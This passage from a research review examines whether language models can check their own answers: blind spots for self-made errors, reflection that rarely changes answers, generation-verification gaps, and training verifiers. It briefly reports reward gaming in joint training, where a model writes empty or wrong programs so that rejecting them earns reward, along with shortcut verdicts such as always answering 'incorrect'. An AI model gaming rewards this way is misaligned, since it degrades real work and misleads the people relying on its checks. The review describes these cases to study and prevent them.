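Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. DeepSeek-V3's average success rate rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as that of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The models therefore had the knowledge they needed. But the blind spot need not be a failure of monitoring, because a model may have registered its error without acting on it. A user's message calls for a response, whereas a model that has just stated an answer can stop, and "Wait" may only have made it continue. Every test item contained an error, so the results do not show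 how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The figure is much lower for models' natural errors. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch, since they may have missed others for reasons besides ignorance. But it suggests that tests with planted errors greatly overstate how much a model could gain by reviewing its own work as if it were someone else's.

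Even for planted errors, the blind spot may depend on how the experiment is set up. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of open models often recovered after the researchers altered their reasoning partway through, including some models not trained in long reasoning. Some acknowledged the error, while others corrected it without comment. The paper concludes that training for reasoning amplifies an ability that ordinary models already have.

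### Checks that leave the answer unchanged

Reasoning models can write out a second calculation before they commit to an answer, so they should be able to avoid the timing problem in the addition study. They appear to check their work a great deal, and *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this checking changes the answer. The study covered eight reasoning models, with 3,427 solutions from each on five sets of mathematics problems. The researchers used another model to find every possible answer reached in the reasoning, then compared each one with the next.

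More than 90% of the reasoning between successive answers confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models did more of this checking on easier problems. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) likewise found that reflection on easier problems consists mostly of rechecking results and seldom of reconsidering the approach.

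These percentages make the checks look worse than they are. If most first answers are right, a good checker should confirm most of them, so the share of wrong answers it fixes matters more. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of its first answers were therefore wrong, and further reasoning would have fixed a net 3.8 points, or a fifth of them. The fraction was over half on MATH-500, the easiest set (3 of 5.6 points), and about a sixth on the difficult AIME 2025 competition (5.8 of 35). These fractions are probably somewhat too high, because the program that detected the first answer may sometimes have stopped the model too early.

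Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* that most of the checks models make after settling on an answer repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could reveal a mistake. In DeepSeek-R1, these checks fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. In QwQ, another reasoning model, they fixed none and made three right answers wrong.

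The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the two models had failed to correct, cut off the text after the first wrong answer, and prompted the models to look for causes of failure, consider alternatives and adjust their strategy. This corrected 43 of them. But the researchers had chosen only wrong answers, and asking a model to explain a failure implies that there was one. The result is better evidence that the models could correct these errors than that they could detect them. The researchers also did not compare this prompt with simply letting the models try again, or test what it does to right answers.

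A check could also influence the answer without visibly changing it, or look thorough and have no influence at all. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured this by slightly altering the numbers in a reasoning step and asking the model for its answer immediately afterwards. They did so once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects on the probability of the model's original answer:

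score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers this probability from 0.96 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.20) / 2, or about 0.11. The second condition matters because a step that checks the reasoning may seem unnecessary when the reasoning is sound, even if the model would rely on that step after a mistake.

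On the MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights, and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. As with the consistency heads, the right result was available and the model did not use it. The method may miss some useful checks because the researchers ask for the answer right after the step and so cannot detect an effect on later reasoning.

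### When another look helps

Other results show that reasoning models can use their checks. Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B overcame 92% of the errors planted in its own replies to grade-school problems, slightly more than the 89% it overcame in users' messages. Chen and colleagues report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitors itself more effectively than R1. Zhao and colleagues steered a model's activations at a check it had disregarded, and could make it use the check and correct an earlier error.

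Reasoning models overcome many planted errors but few of their own, probably because the two tests include different kinds of errors. Redoing a calculation exposes a planted error that the model would not have made, but the model may repeat an error of its own.

Another attempt should help most when the model could easily have answered differently. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports some support for this from more than a million reasoning traces. Spontaneous changes of approach were rare, did not become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy. But when the researchers triggered a change of approach at points where the model was highly uncertain, accuracy reliably improved. A simple measure of uncertainty was therefore useful for deciding when to try again, even without a separate ability to find the error.

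## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. Similarly, solving a Sudoku puzzle may take many false starts, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits. If checking is also easier than solving for language models, they could judge answers to problems that they usually fail to solve.

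For some tasks, judging an answer is no easier than producing it. A person who has never learned the capital of Australia cannot check whether it is Canberra, because checking the name takes the same memory as supplying it. However, a faint memory might be enough to recognise the name but not to recall it.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage by how much a model's results improve when a verifier filters its answers. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define the generation-verification gap as

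gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the average quality of f's answers, which for most tasks is accuracy. The verifier g gives each answer a score, û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for a score of at least 8 out of 10 and 0 for anything lower. The term f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers to each question after this weighting. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model's average answer quality improves when its answers are weighted by its own scores.

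Suppose a model is right on 40% of single tries. If it samples four answers to each question and picks a right one 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points. Picking at random would leave it at 40%, a gap of zero. The verifier does not have to be very accurate to produce a 15-point gap. If 40 of 100 answers to a question are right, and the verifier keeps 22 of those and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, then 22 of the 40 answers it keeps are right, or 55%.

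Because the weighting compares answers to the same question, a verifier whose scores reflected only how hard each question was would produce no gap. The gap also depends on how much the model's answers vary. If the model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, at least one of its four answers is right 87% of the time, so a perfect verifier could achieve a gap of 47 points. If it always gets the same 40% of questions right and never the others, the gap is zero for any verifier.

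Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement:

relative gap = average of (accuracy after weighting − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

With a 40% chance on every question, a gap of 15 points is a relative gap of 15/60, or 25%.

### From larger models to reasoning models

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which have not yet been trained further to act as chatbots, in several families including Qwen-2 and Llama 3. On two sets of mathematics problems, using their own judgments of the answers did not improve the smallest models' results. When the models reasoned in writing before scoring an answer, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train them, but the absolute gap did not.

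The results for sudoku were less regular. On 4 × 4 puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model was right on 8.8% of single tries, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. The next largest model, with a tenth as many weights, gained nothing, although the rules for checking a grid are simple. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku. On a set of factual questions, the largest model answered 41% correctly and filtering added less than 0.3 points, as one would expect if checking a fact relies on the same memory as recalling it.

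Later models did not continue the upward trend. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks. They used a similar measure, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The strongest reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. They were more useful for checking answers from other model families. Across the verifiers tested, models accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

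One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, a gap of zero is ambiguous, because a second check would find no more errors if the model had already corrected every one it could detect. But the phrases aren't evidence that the checks caught errors, and Kang and colleagues found that most such checks only confirm the earlier answer.

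Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on knowledge. They attribute the smaller gains in matrix multiplication to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product, but multiplying both sides by a random vector exposes most wrong products with little work. As with sudoku, an easy check does not help a model that cannot apply it.

Some studies compare accuracy at judging with accuracy at answering, which can be misleading. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered only 20% of a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. In their main comparison of checking methods, however, only 13% of the answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate, better than any of the methods. Their most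 precise method, which combined repeated checks by two models, was 85.4% accurate. It was still useful, because 40% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 13% of all the answers. Some of that improvement could come from accepting answers to easier questions.

Nie and colleagues then applied a similar method to questions that had gone unanswered for years on the website Stack Exchange. Human reviewers checked answers that the method had accepted for 91 of these questions and confirmed correct answers to 10.

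*Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three models to check their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, one step at a time. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. They therefore did better than if they had accepted every step, which would have made the two shares equal. But if most steps in a solution are wrong, a model that rejected every step would also judge more steps correctly than it had got right.

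### Facts that models recognise before they can recall them

Whether facts show almost no gap between judging an answer and producing it depends on when and how the gap is measured. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) followed individual facts through training. Because nobody knows how often a given real fact has appeared in a model's training data, they invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine and politics, including that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.

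They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten paraphrases of each fact. They tested generation by asking what cures the disease, and verification by asking whether Hoibalbali cures it and whether some other substance does. The training text never included such questions. The verification score averaged accuracy on right and wrong candidates, so a model that guessed would get 50%.

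Every model learned to verify answers before it learned to generate them. For a time, the models could judge candidate answers well above chance but almost never produced the correct answer themselves. Generation then caught up and the gap usually closed, sooner in the larger models, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

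Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap between generating and verifying. The models' ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. That level was higher in larger models and in models trained longer on the original facts.

The researchers also changed some facts by training the models on sentences with a new answer in place of the old one. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. None of the new training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong.

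Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same stages occur in leading commercial models, using real facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For the least covered facts, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 could neither produce nor verify the answer. As coverage increased, they could first verify the answer and then also produce it. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when checking scores it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. Verification remained easier even when the models reasoned for longer.

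Song and colleagues found almost no gap for facts because their verifiers had to choose among answers that the model itself had produced. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidates, and models tend to reject errors supplied to them more readily than their own. The choice of wrong answer also mattered in their study. Models asked which song held a given place in the American charts were worse at rejecting the song from the week before or after than a random song from the top ten.

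Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat generating and verifying facts as distinct capabilities. The order in which the two appear is weak evidence for this, because one memory could support both. Suppose that, early in training, a model gives the correct name, "Hoibalbali", a probability of 1% and thousands of other names 0.01% or less each. It will almost never produce the correct name, even though it rates that name at least 100 times as probable as any other. A model therefore needs a much weaker memory to answer a yes-or-no question than to answer an open one.

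The results count against the idea that the models verified facts by answering the question again. A model that cannot produce the name "Hoibalbali" cannot check it that way. After an update, answering again would give the new answer and lead the model to reject the old one, but the models still accepted the old answer. They seem to have recognized the disease and the cure as a familiar pair rather than recalled the cure. Familiarity is a poor guide to the truth when the facts have changed.

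### A gap without a checker

Outside factual recall, a positive gap may not involve judging an answer. Majority voting, a common way to choose among samples, takes the most frequent answer without examining any of them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) treats voting as one way to get a positive gap.

Suppose the model that is right on 40% of single tries splits the other 60% evenly among five wrong answers. Voting over four samples, with ties broken at random, then picks the right answer about 53% of the time, a gap of 13 points, which is nearly as large as the 15 in the earlier example. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong, voting picks the right answer only 35% of the time, and the gap is −5 points.

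Voting thus amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. In first-order terms, it gives a better estimate of the signal that produced the answers but adds no new evaluation of them. Agreement can also diverge widely from correctness. When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, accuracy rose at first, but after long training the model gave nearly the same final answer to every question.

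A verifier's gap is therefore evidence of checking only if the verifier beats a vote on the same samples. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, testing three small models on GSM8K and two of them on MATH-500 and a harder set, JEEBench. Half of the problems were originals and half were altered versions. When a model's four answers disagreed, a checker compared each solution with the conditions in the problem and marked it sound or flawed. The checker was either the model that wrote the solutions or a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b.

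| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single try | 85.1% | 51.6% | 20.5% |
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks its own answers | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Larger model checks them | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Perfect choice among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Self-checking gave slightly better results than a single try on two of the three sets, but worse results than voting on all three. The small improvement may not have come from the checks, because the procedure used the vote whenever the solver approved several answers or none.

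Agrawal and colleagues also calculated how informative a checker's verdict must be before it justifies overruling a vote. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. The odds that the first is right are therefore about 32 times as high, so choosing the second is justified only if the checker is more than 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The solvers were only 1.6 times as likely to do so when they checked themselves, while the larger model was 47.5 times as likely.

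The larger model added something that voting lacked, but it may have done so by solving the problems itself. Agrawal and colleagues included only altered problems that this model could solve, and they did not measure how many of the original problems it could solve, which they list as a missing control.

### Judging answers to questions the judge cannot solve

*Variation in Verification* examined the written reasoning of 15 models as they judged solutions, and found that the models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When a model rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake in its own solution 39.1% of the time.

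As problems got harder, the verifiers accepted fewer of the right answers, but their rate of rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. A verifier that checks answers by solving the problem again would produce this pattern. When it gets a hard problem wrong, it will reject the right answer, but it will also reject most wrong answers, because many wrong answers are possible and few will match its own.

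In other results from the paper, the verifier seems to look for faults in a solution rather than solve the problem again. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weaker models' solutions more often contained surface errors such as contradictions, which a reader can notice without solving the problem. However, the verifier might also have shared more errors with the stronger model. If so, it would have accepted those errors after solving the problems itself, because it would have reached the same wrong answers.

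A more direct test is to separate the questions that the verifier can answer from those it cannot. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, did so with 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Five models judged whether each response was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of human graders, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

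κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the two agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of responses and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 0 means their agreement is no better than chance.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly | Same wrongly answered questions, with a human answer key |
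|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .46 | .21 | .67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .62 | .21 | .72 |
| Phi-4 | .48 | .07 | .57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .31 | .13 | .55 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | .23 | .26 | .59 |

For four of the five judges, agreement fell by more than half on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. The exception, Yi, also had the lowest agreement on questions it had answered correctly. Agreement recovered for all five when they had a correct answer to compare against. The judges could evidently tell whether two answers matched, and they mainly lacked a correct answer of their own.

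Agreement on the questions the judges had answered incorrectly was low but still better than chance, so they may have some ability to recognize correct answers they can't produce. They may also have solved some of these questions while judging. Krumdick and colleagues classified each question by a single attempt, and a judge that fails once may succeed on another try, especially since each verdict was the majority of five.

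They also gave each judge its own answer as the key. This made all five judges worse at choosing the better of two responses on questions they had got wrong. GPT-4o's kappa, for example, fell from .28 to .14. The drop suggests that without the key the judges were not relying entirely on their own wrong answers, though the individual differences are within the margin of error. When the judges graded one response at a time, the same wrong key improved agreement for four of the five, because most wrong responses don't match the wrong key either and can still be marked wrong.

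A clear case for recognition would need a verifier that fails a question on many attempts, and candidates that include its own usual mistake. Suppose a model answers 398 every time it tries 17 × 24:

| Candidate answer | Verdict from solving again | Verdict from successful recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 408 (right) | Reject | Accept |
| 398 (the model's usual mistake) | Accept | Reject |
| 418 (another wrong answer) | Reject | Reject |

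Good performance on answers like 418 doesn't show whether a model recognizes the right answer or solves the problem again. The useful comparison is between 408, the right answer, and 398, the model's own mistake. If the model recognizes right answers, it should accept 408 more often than 398. The experiments with invented facts come close to showing this for right answers, since models accepted names they could not produce. For reasoning problems, the evidence on a model's own mistakes points the other way, because the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers more often when they had written them. Solving the problem again would have this effect, but so would a preference for familiar wording, which doesn't require solving anything.

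## Training a model to check without training it to solve

A direct way to test whether checking is separate from solving is to train one ability and measure whether the other also improves. Comparing finished models cannot fully separate the two, because the training that made a model good at one has usually helped with the other. If only the trained ability improves, the two can be learned separately. If both improve, they may share a mechanism, or the training for one may have included practice at the other.

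### Actors and critics

Reinforcement learning has long trained systems to act and evaluate together. A system tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that did better than expected. In actor-critic methods, one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, learns to predict the reward.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, set out how this works for a language model. The actor is the language model itself, and each token it writes is an action. The critic is a second model that reads the question and the text so far and predicts the final reward. With their settings, each token gets a score called its advantage:

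advantage = reward − critic's prediction

Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 and the answer then earns a reward of 1. The advantage is 0.6, so training makes the token more probable. If the answer earns 0, the advantage is −0.4 and training makes the token less probable. Training also moves the critic's prediction towards the actual reward.

The critic has its own objective, so it could improve while the actor stays the same. But it forecasts reward, which is different from judging finished work. Before the actor writes anything, the critic can only estimate how hard the question is for this actor. Partway through, its prediction also depends on what the actor is likely to do next. If the actor has made a mistake in working out 17 × 24 but usually corrects such mistakes, a good critic will still predict a high reward. It will predict a low one for work that is correct so far if the actor tends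 to go wrong at the next step.

The two tasks are the same only once the answer is complete, when only its reward remains to be predicted. Even then, the actor has no access to the critic's prediction, which training uses only to adjust the actor's weights. When a user asks the model whether its answer is right, the reply therefore comes from the actor, without the critic's prediction.

The reward comes from a verifier, which examines the finished output. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a verifier may be an exact answer checker, a compiler, a unit test, a proof checker or a learned model. A language model can therefore learn to verify outputs too, if training rewards it for correct verdicts.

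### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. One version learned only to solve mathematics problems, and the other learned only to judge its own solutions to them. Both trained on the same set of problems for 1,000 steps.

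Their training method, GRPO, has no critic. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and the advantage of an attempt depends on how its reward compares with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. In solving training, an attempt is rewarded for reaching the known answer. In checking training, an attempt is a verdict on a solution and is rewarded for agreeing with an automatic answer checker, so the model is never directly rewarded for solving a problem.

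The model in training generated the solutions, so the examples of errors changed as its own errors did. The researchers discarded solutions that were malformed, too long or without a single final answer. They also dropped questions that the model got wrong on every attempt, since these were probably too hard to learn from. From the rest, they drew equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, spread across many different questions.

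Balancing right and wrong solutions matters because a model that gets 80% of its answers wrong could otherwise earn 80% of the rewards by always replying "incorrect". With equal numbers of each, always giving the same verdict earns only half. However, a model could still earn more than half by judging how hard the question is and ignoring the solution. Suppose three-quarters of the right solutions are to easy questions and three-quarters of the wrong ones are to hard questions. A model that accepted every solution to an easy question and rejected the rest would be right 75% of the time. Pairing each right solution with a wrong one to the same question would remove this shortcut.

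The table gives the results. To measure checking, the researchers had the models judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Solving is the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, and length is the average number of tokens per answer.

| Model | Further training | Checking | Solving | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 45.6% | – | – |
| 1.5B | Solving | 46.0% | 20.2% | 1,604 |
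| 1.5B | Checking | 62.3% | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3B | None | 59.8% | – | – |
| 3B | Solving | 55.2% | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| 3B | Checking | 65.7% | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7B | None | 64.5% | – | – |
| 7B | Solving | 68.8% | 38.9% | 4,458 |
| 7B | Checking | 69.5% | 38.4% | 1,152 |

### An asymmetry that fades in the largest model

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not improve checking, but learning to check does improve solving. The first claim fits the results for the two smaller models. At 1.5 billion weights, training to solve raised checking accuracy by 0.4 points, while training to check raised it by 16.7. At 3 billion, training to solve lowered checking accuracy by 4.6 points. But at 7 billion, training to solve raised checking accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to check.

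The difference between the models may be partly due to whose work they were judging. If a model checks an answer by solving the problem again, getting better at solving should help it less when the answer is its own, because it may repeat its mistake. Chen and colleagues also tracked the 1.5-billion-weight model's verdicts on its own answers during training, and found that training it to solve problems did not improve those verdicts.

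Accuracy also depends on how readily a model accepts solutions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same six sets of problems that average 64%. If the solutions in the checking test were right about that often, a model that accepted all of them would score 64%, close to the 7-billion-weight model's score before training. The smallest model started at 45.6%, so more than a quarter of its improvement only brought it up to the 50% expected from random guessing. Changes of a few points could therefore come from accepting or rejecting more solutions. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions would show whether the models became better at telling them apart.

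### Whether checking improves solving

Training for checking gave about the same solving accuracy as training for solving. Whether it improved solving depends on the models' accuracy before training, which two other papers also report. *A Sober Look* covers all six problem sets, and Liu and colleagues cover all but the AIME 2025 competition. The table compares their averages with those of Chen and colleagues on the same sets.

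| Model | Start, six sets | Solving-trained | Checking-trained | Start, five sets | Solving-trained | Checking-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.9% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 15.5% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| 3B | – | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.8% | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| 7B | 37.2% | 38.9% | 38.4% | 41.2% | 43.1% | 43.8% |

On six test sets, neither kind of training made much difference. On five test sets, the smallest model appears to improve considerably, but its starting score depends heavily on the test conditions. On MATH-500 alone, Liu and colleagues report a starting score of 37.5%, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 57.5%. Liu and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature, which may explain part of the gap. Comparisons across papers therefore cannot establish a gain of one or two points.

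Training the model to solve problems may have been a weak standard of comparison. In both papers, the untrained 7-billion-weight model solved more of MATH-500 (77.1% and 73.8%) than the version that Chen and colleagues trained to solve problems (70.9%). If training the model to solve problems achieved little, training it to check solutions could match that result while also achieving little.

One comparison within the study avoids these differences in test conditions. It uses the majority answer from repeated attempts by the 1.5-billion-weight model. On MATH-500, this answer was right 52.2% of the time before further training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. The gain from training to check amounts to 15 problems. Training to check also improved the result by 3.4 points on OlympiadBench and 1.9 points on Minerva, two other sets of difficult problems, but made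 no difference on AIME 2025. Together with training curves that show solving improve, these results make some transfer from checking to solving likely, though it seems to be small.

Such transfer could occur even if solving and fault-finding depend on different mechanisms. If a model checks an answer by solving the problem again, as the verifiers in *Variation in Verification* often did, rewarding its verdict also rewards the solving that led to it, even though the training gives no reward for a solution itself. To train only fault-finding, researchers would need examples in which solving the problem gives no advantage. For instance, they could show the model the correct answer and ask where the reasoning went wrong.

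The checking-trained models also wrote shorter answers. The largest used about a quarter as many tokens as its solving-trained counterpart. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become better at recognising when a solution needed checking, and so wrote fewer checks that changed nothing. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The checking-trained model recovered from the mistakes much more often than the starting model did, while the solving-trained model recovered only slightly more often. This supports their explanation, but models catch planted errors more readily than their own.

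Results were more modest when the researchers combined the smallest model's verdicts on its own answers with a majority vote among those answers. When the model had been trained to solve problems, adding its verdicts changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.2 points on four sets of problems. When it had been trained to check answers, the changes ranged from 0 to +3.4 points, though the largest gain amounted to one problem out of 30. Verdicts from the model trained to check seem to contain a little information that agreement among the answers does not.

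### Training both abilities together

If checking and solving are separately learnable, adding checking to ordinary solving training should improve a model's judgments of its answers without necessarily improving the answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method called RISE. They trained Qwen2.5 models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, using 8,523 mathematics problems. At each step, the model solved problems, then critiqued and scored some of its solutions. It earned a reward when its score matched that of an automatic answer checker. The number of solutions it judged was an eighth of the size of the solving batch.

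The comparison models had the same solving training, including a critic, but no practice at giving verdicts. These are the results on MATH-500, where each model judged its own answers:

| Model | Solving, without checking practice | Solving, with it | Checking, without checking practice | Checking, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| 3B | 64.2% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 81.0% |
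| 7B | 74.5% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 83.8% |

When the models had no practice at checking, the accuracy of each model's verdicts was within 1.4 points of the accuracy of its answers. We would expect this if the models accepted nearly every answer, because a model that accepts everything gives a correct verdict only when the answer is correct. *FABSVer* (2026) likewise notes that models trained to solve problems in this way often judge their wrong answers to be right. Training with a critic evidently did not teach the actor to judge its own work.

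Training models to check answers made their verdicts 8 to 22 points more accurate and changed their solving accuracy by less than a point. The trained verdicts were also 9 to 21 points more accurate than accepting every answer, so the models had learned to tell at least some right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that models can learn to check separately from learning to solve, although these models could still have used each question's difficulty as a cue.

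The averages over all five sets of problems are less impressive than they look. The smallest model's checking accuracy rose from 26.8% to 74.5%, but it answered only 24.4% of the problems correctly, so it could have scored about 76% by rejecting every answer. On the AIME 2024 competition, it solved 2.9% of the problems and judged its answers with 85% accuracy, but it could have scored about 97% by rejecting them all. Much of the improvement on hard problems may come from learning to label answers wrong more often.

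Liu and colleagues also trained models to check a fixed collection of answers from a model that had already been trained to solve problems. These models solved problems about as well as before, but they checked their own answers significantly worse than models that practised on their current answers. A checker apparently needs to learn from the errors the solver is making now, which is also why Chen and colleagues collected fresh solutions throughout training.

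Other joint methods have improved solving more. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model to write computer programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. For each problem, the model got four attempts at solving and four at checking, while a comparison model got eight attempts at solving. The jointly trained model still did better on a single try, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Here solving and checking improved together, perhaps because comparing programs taught the model something about writing them.

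Joint training can also make checking look better than it is, because a network that both solves and checks can earn rewards for checking by producing work that is easy to judge. Singh and colleagues describe a collapse in which the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs and then correctly rejects them, so its verdicts become more accurate while its programs get worse. To prevent this, they trained the model's verdicts only on pairs that included at least one correct program. They also rewarded only scores close to the correct extreme, to stop the model from giving every program a middling score, which is never very wrong but carries no information.

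Alternating between training a model to solve and training it to check may improve its solving more than mixing the two in each step. When Chen and colleagues trained models only to solve, average solving accuracy was 20.2% for the smallest model and 38.9% for the largest. Alternating between solving and checking raised these figures to 22.7% and 40.3%, while mixing both into each step gave 21.1% and 37.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest that how training combines the two tasks affects whether checking helps or hinders solving.

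### Training a checker for a fixed solver

Joint training uses the same weights for solving and checking, so changing how the model checks also changes how it solves. Wu and Raghunathan avoided this in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) by training a separate copy of the model as a checker and leaving the solver unchanged. The checker reads a solution, accepts or rejects it, and explains any fault. If it rejects the solution, the solver tries again with this feedback, for up to 20 rounds.

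The checker's training relied on the fact that a model that misses an error can often find it when given a correct solution. One copy of Qwen3-8B received both the attempt and a reference solution, and wrote a verdict and feedback. Another copy was then trained to match those responses without seeing the reference, and was also rewarded for correct verdicts.

On mathematics problems that the solver had originally got right in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, the unchanged solver reached 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions that it had failed in all its initial attempts, it reached 21.0% with the trained checker and 2.1% with the untrained one. Rewarding the checker only for correct verdicts helped only slightly. Such a reward can teach a checker to recognize that a solution is wrong, but not to locate the error, and the solver needs to know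 where the error is to fix it.

A stricter checker would help somewhat just by giving the solver more attempts, since the process stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer. But Wu and Raghunathan found that when the trained and untrained checkers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's acceptances were right three to five times as often. Training had therefore made the checker better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, not just stricter. In another test, they replaced both checkers' verdicts with the true ones, so that only the feedback differed. Results were still 3.2 points better with the trained checker's feedback than with the untrained checker's.

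The reverse experiment, this time in a model with 8 billion weights, supports the asymmetry that Chen and colleagues reported. Wu and Raghunathan trained the model only to solve problems until it stopped improving. Its accuracy on the difficult mathematics problems rose greatly, to about 37%, but it checked its own work only slightly better than the original model did. Training it to check then brought substantial further gains.

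The trained checker may also have learned to solve the problems, and its feedback may have included hints. Results with smaller checkers make this less likely to be the whole explanation. After the same training, a checker with 4 billion weights helped the 8-billion-weight solver reach 26.4%, almost as high as with the larger checker. With a 1.7-billion-weight checker, the solver reached 21.7%, about the same as with an untrained checker of its own size. Testing the checkers as solvers before and after training would show how much of the benefit came from checking rather than solving.

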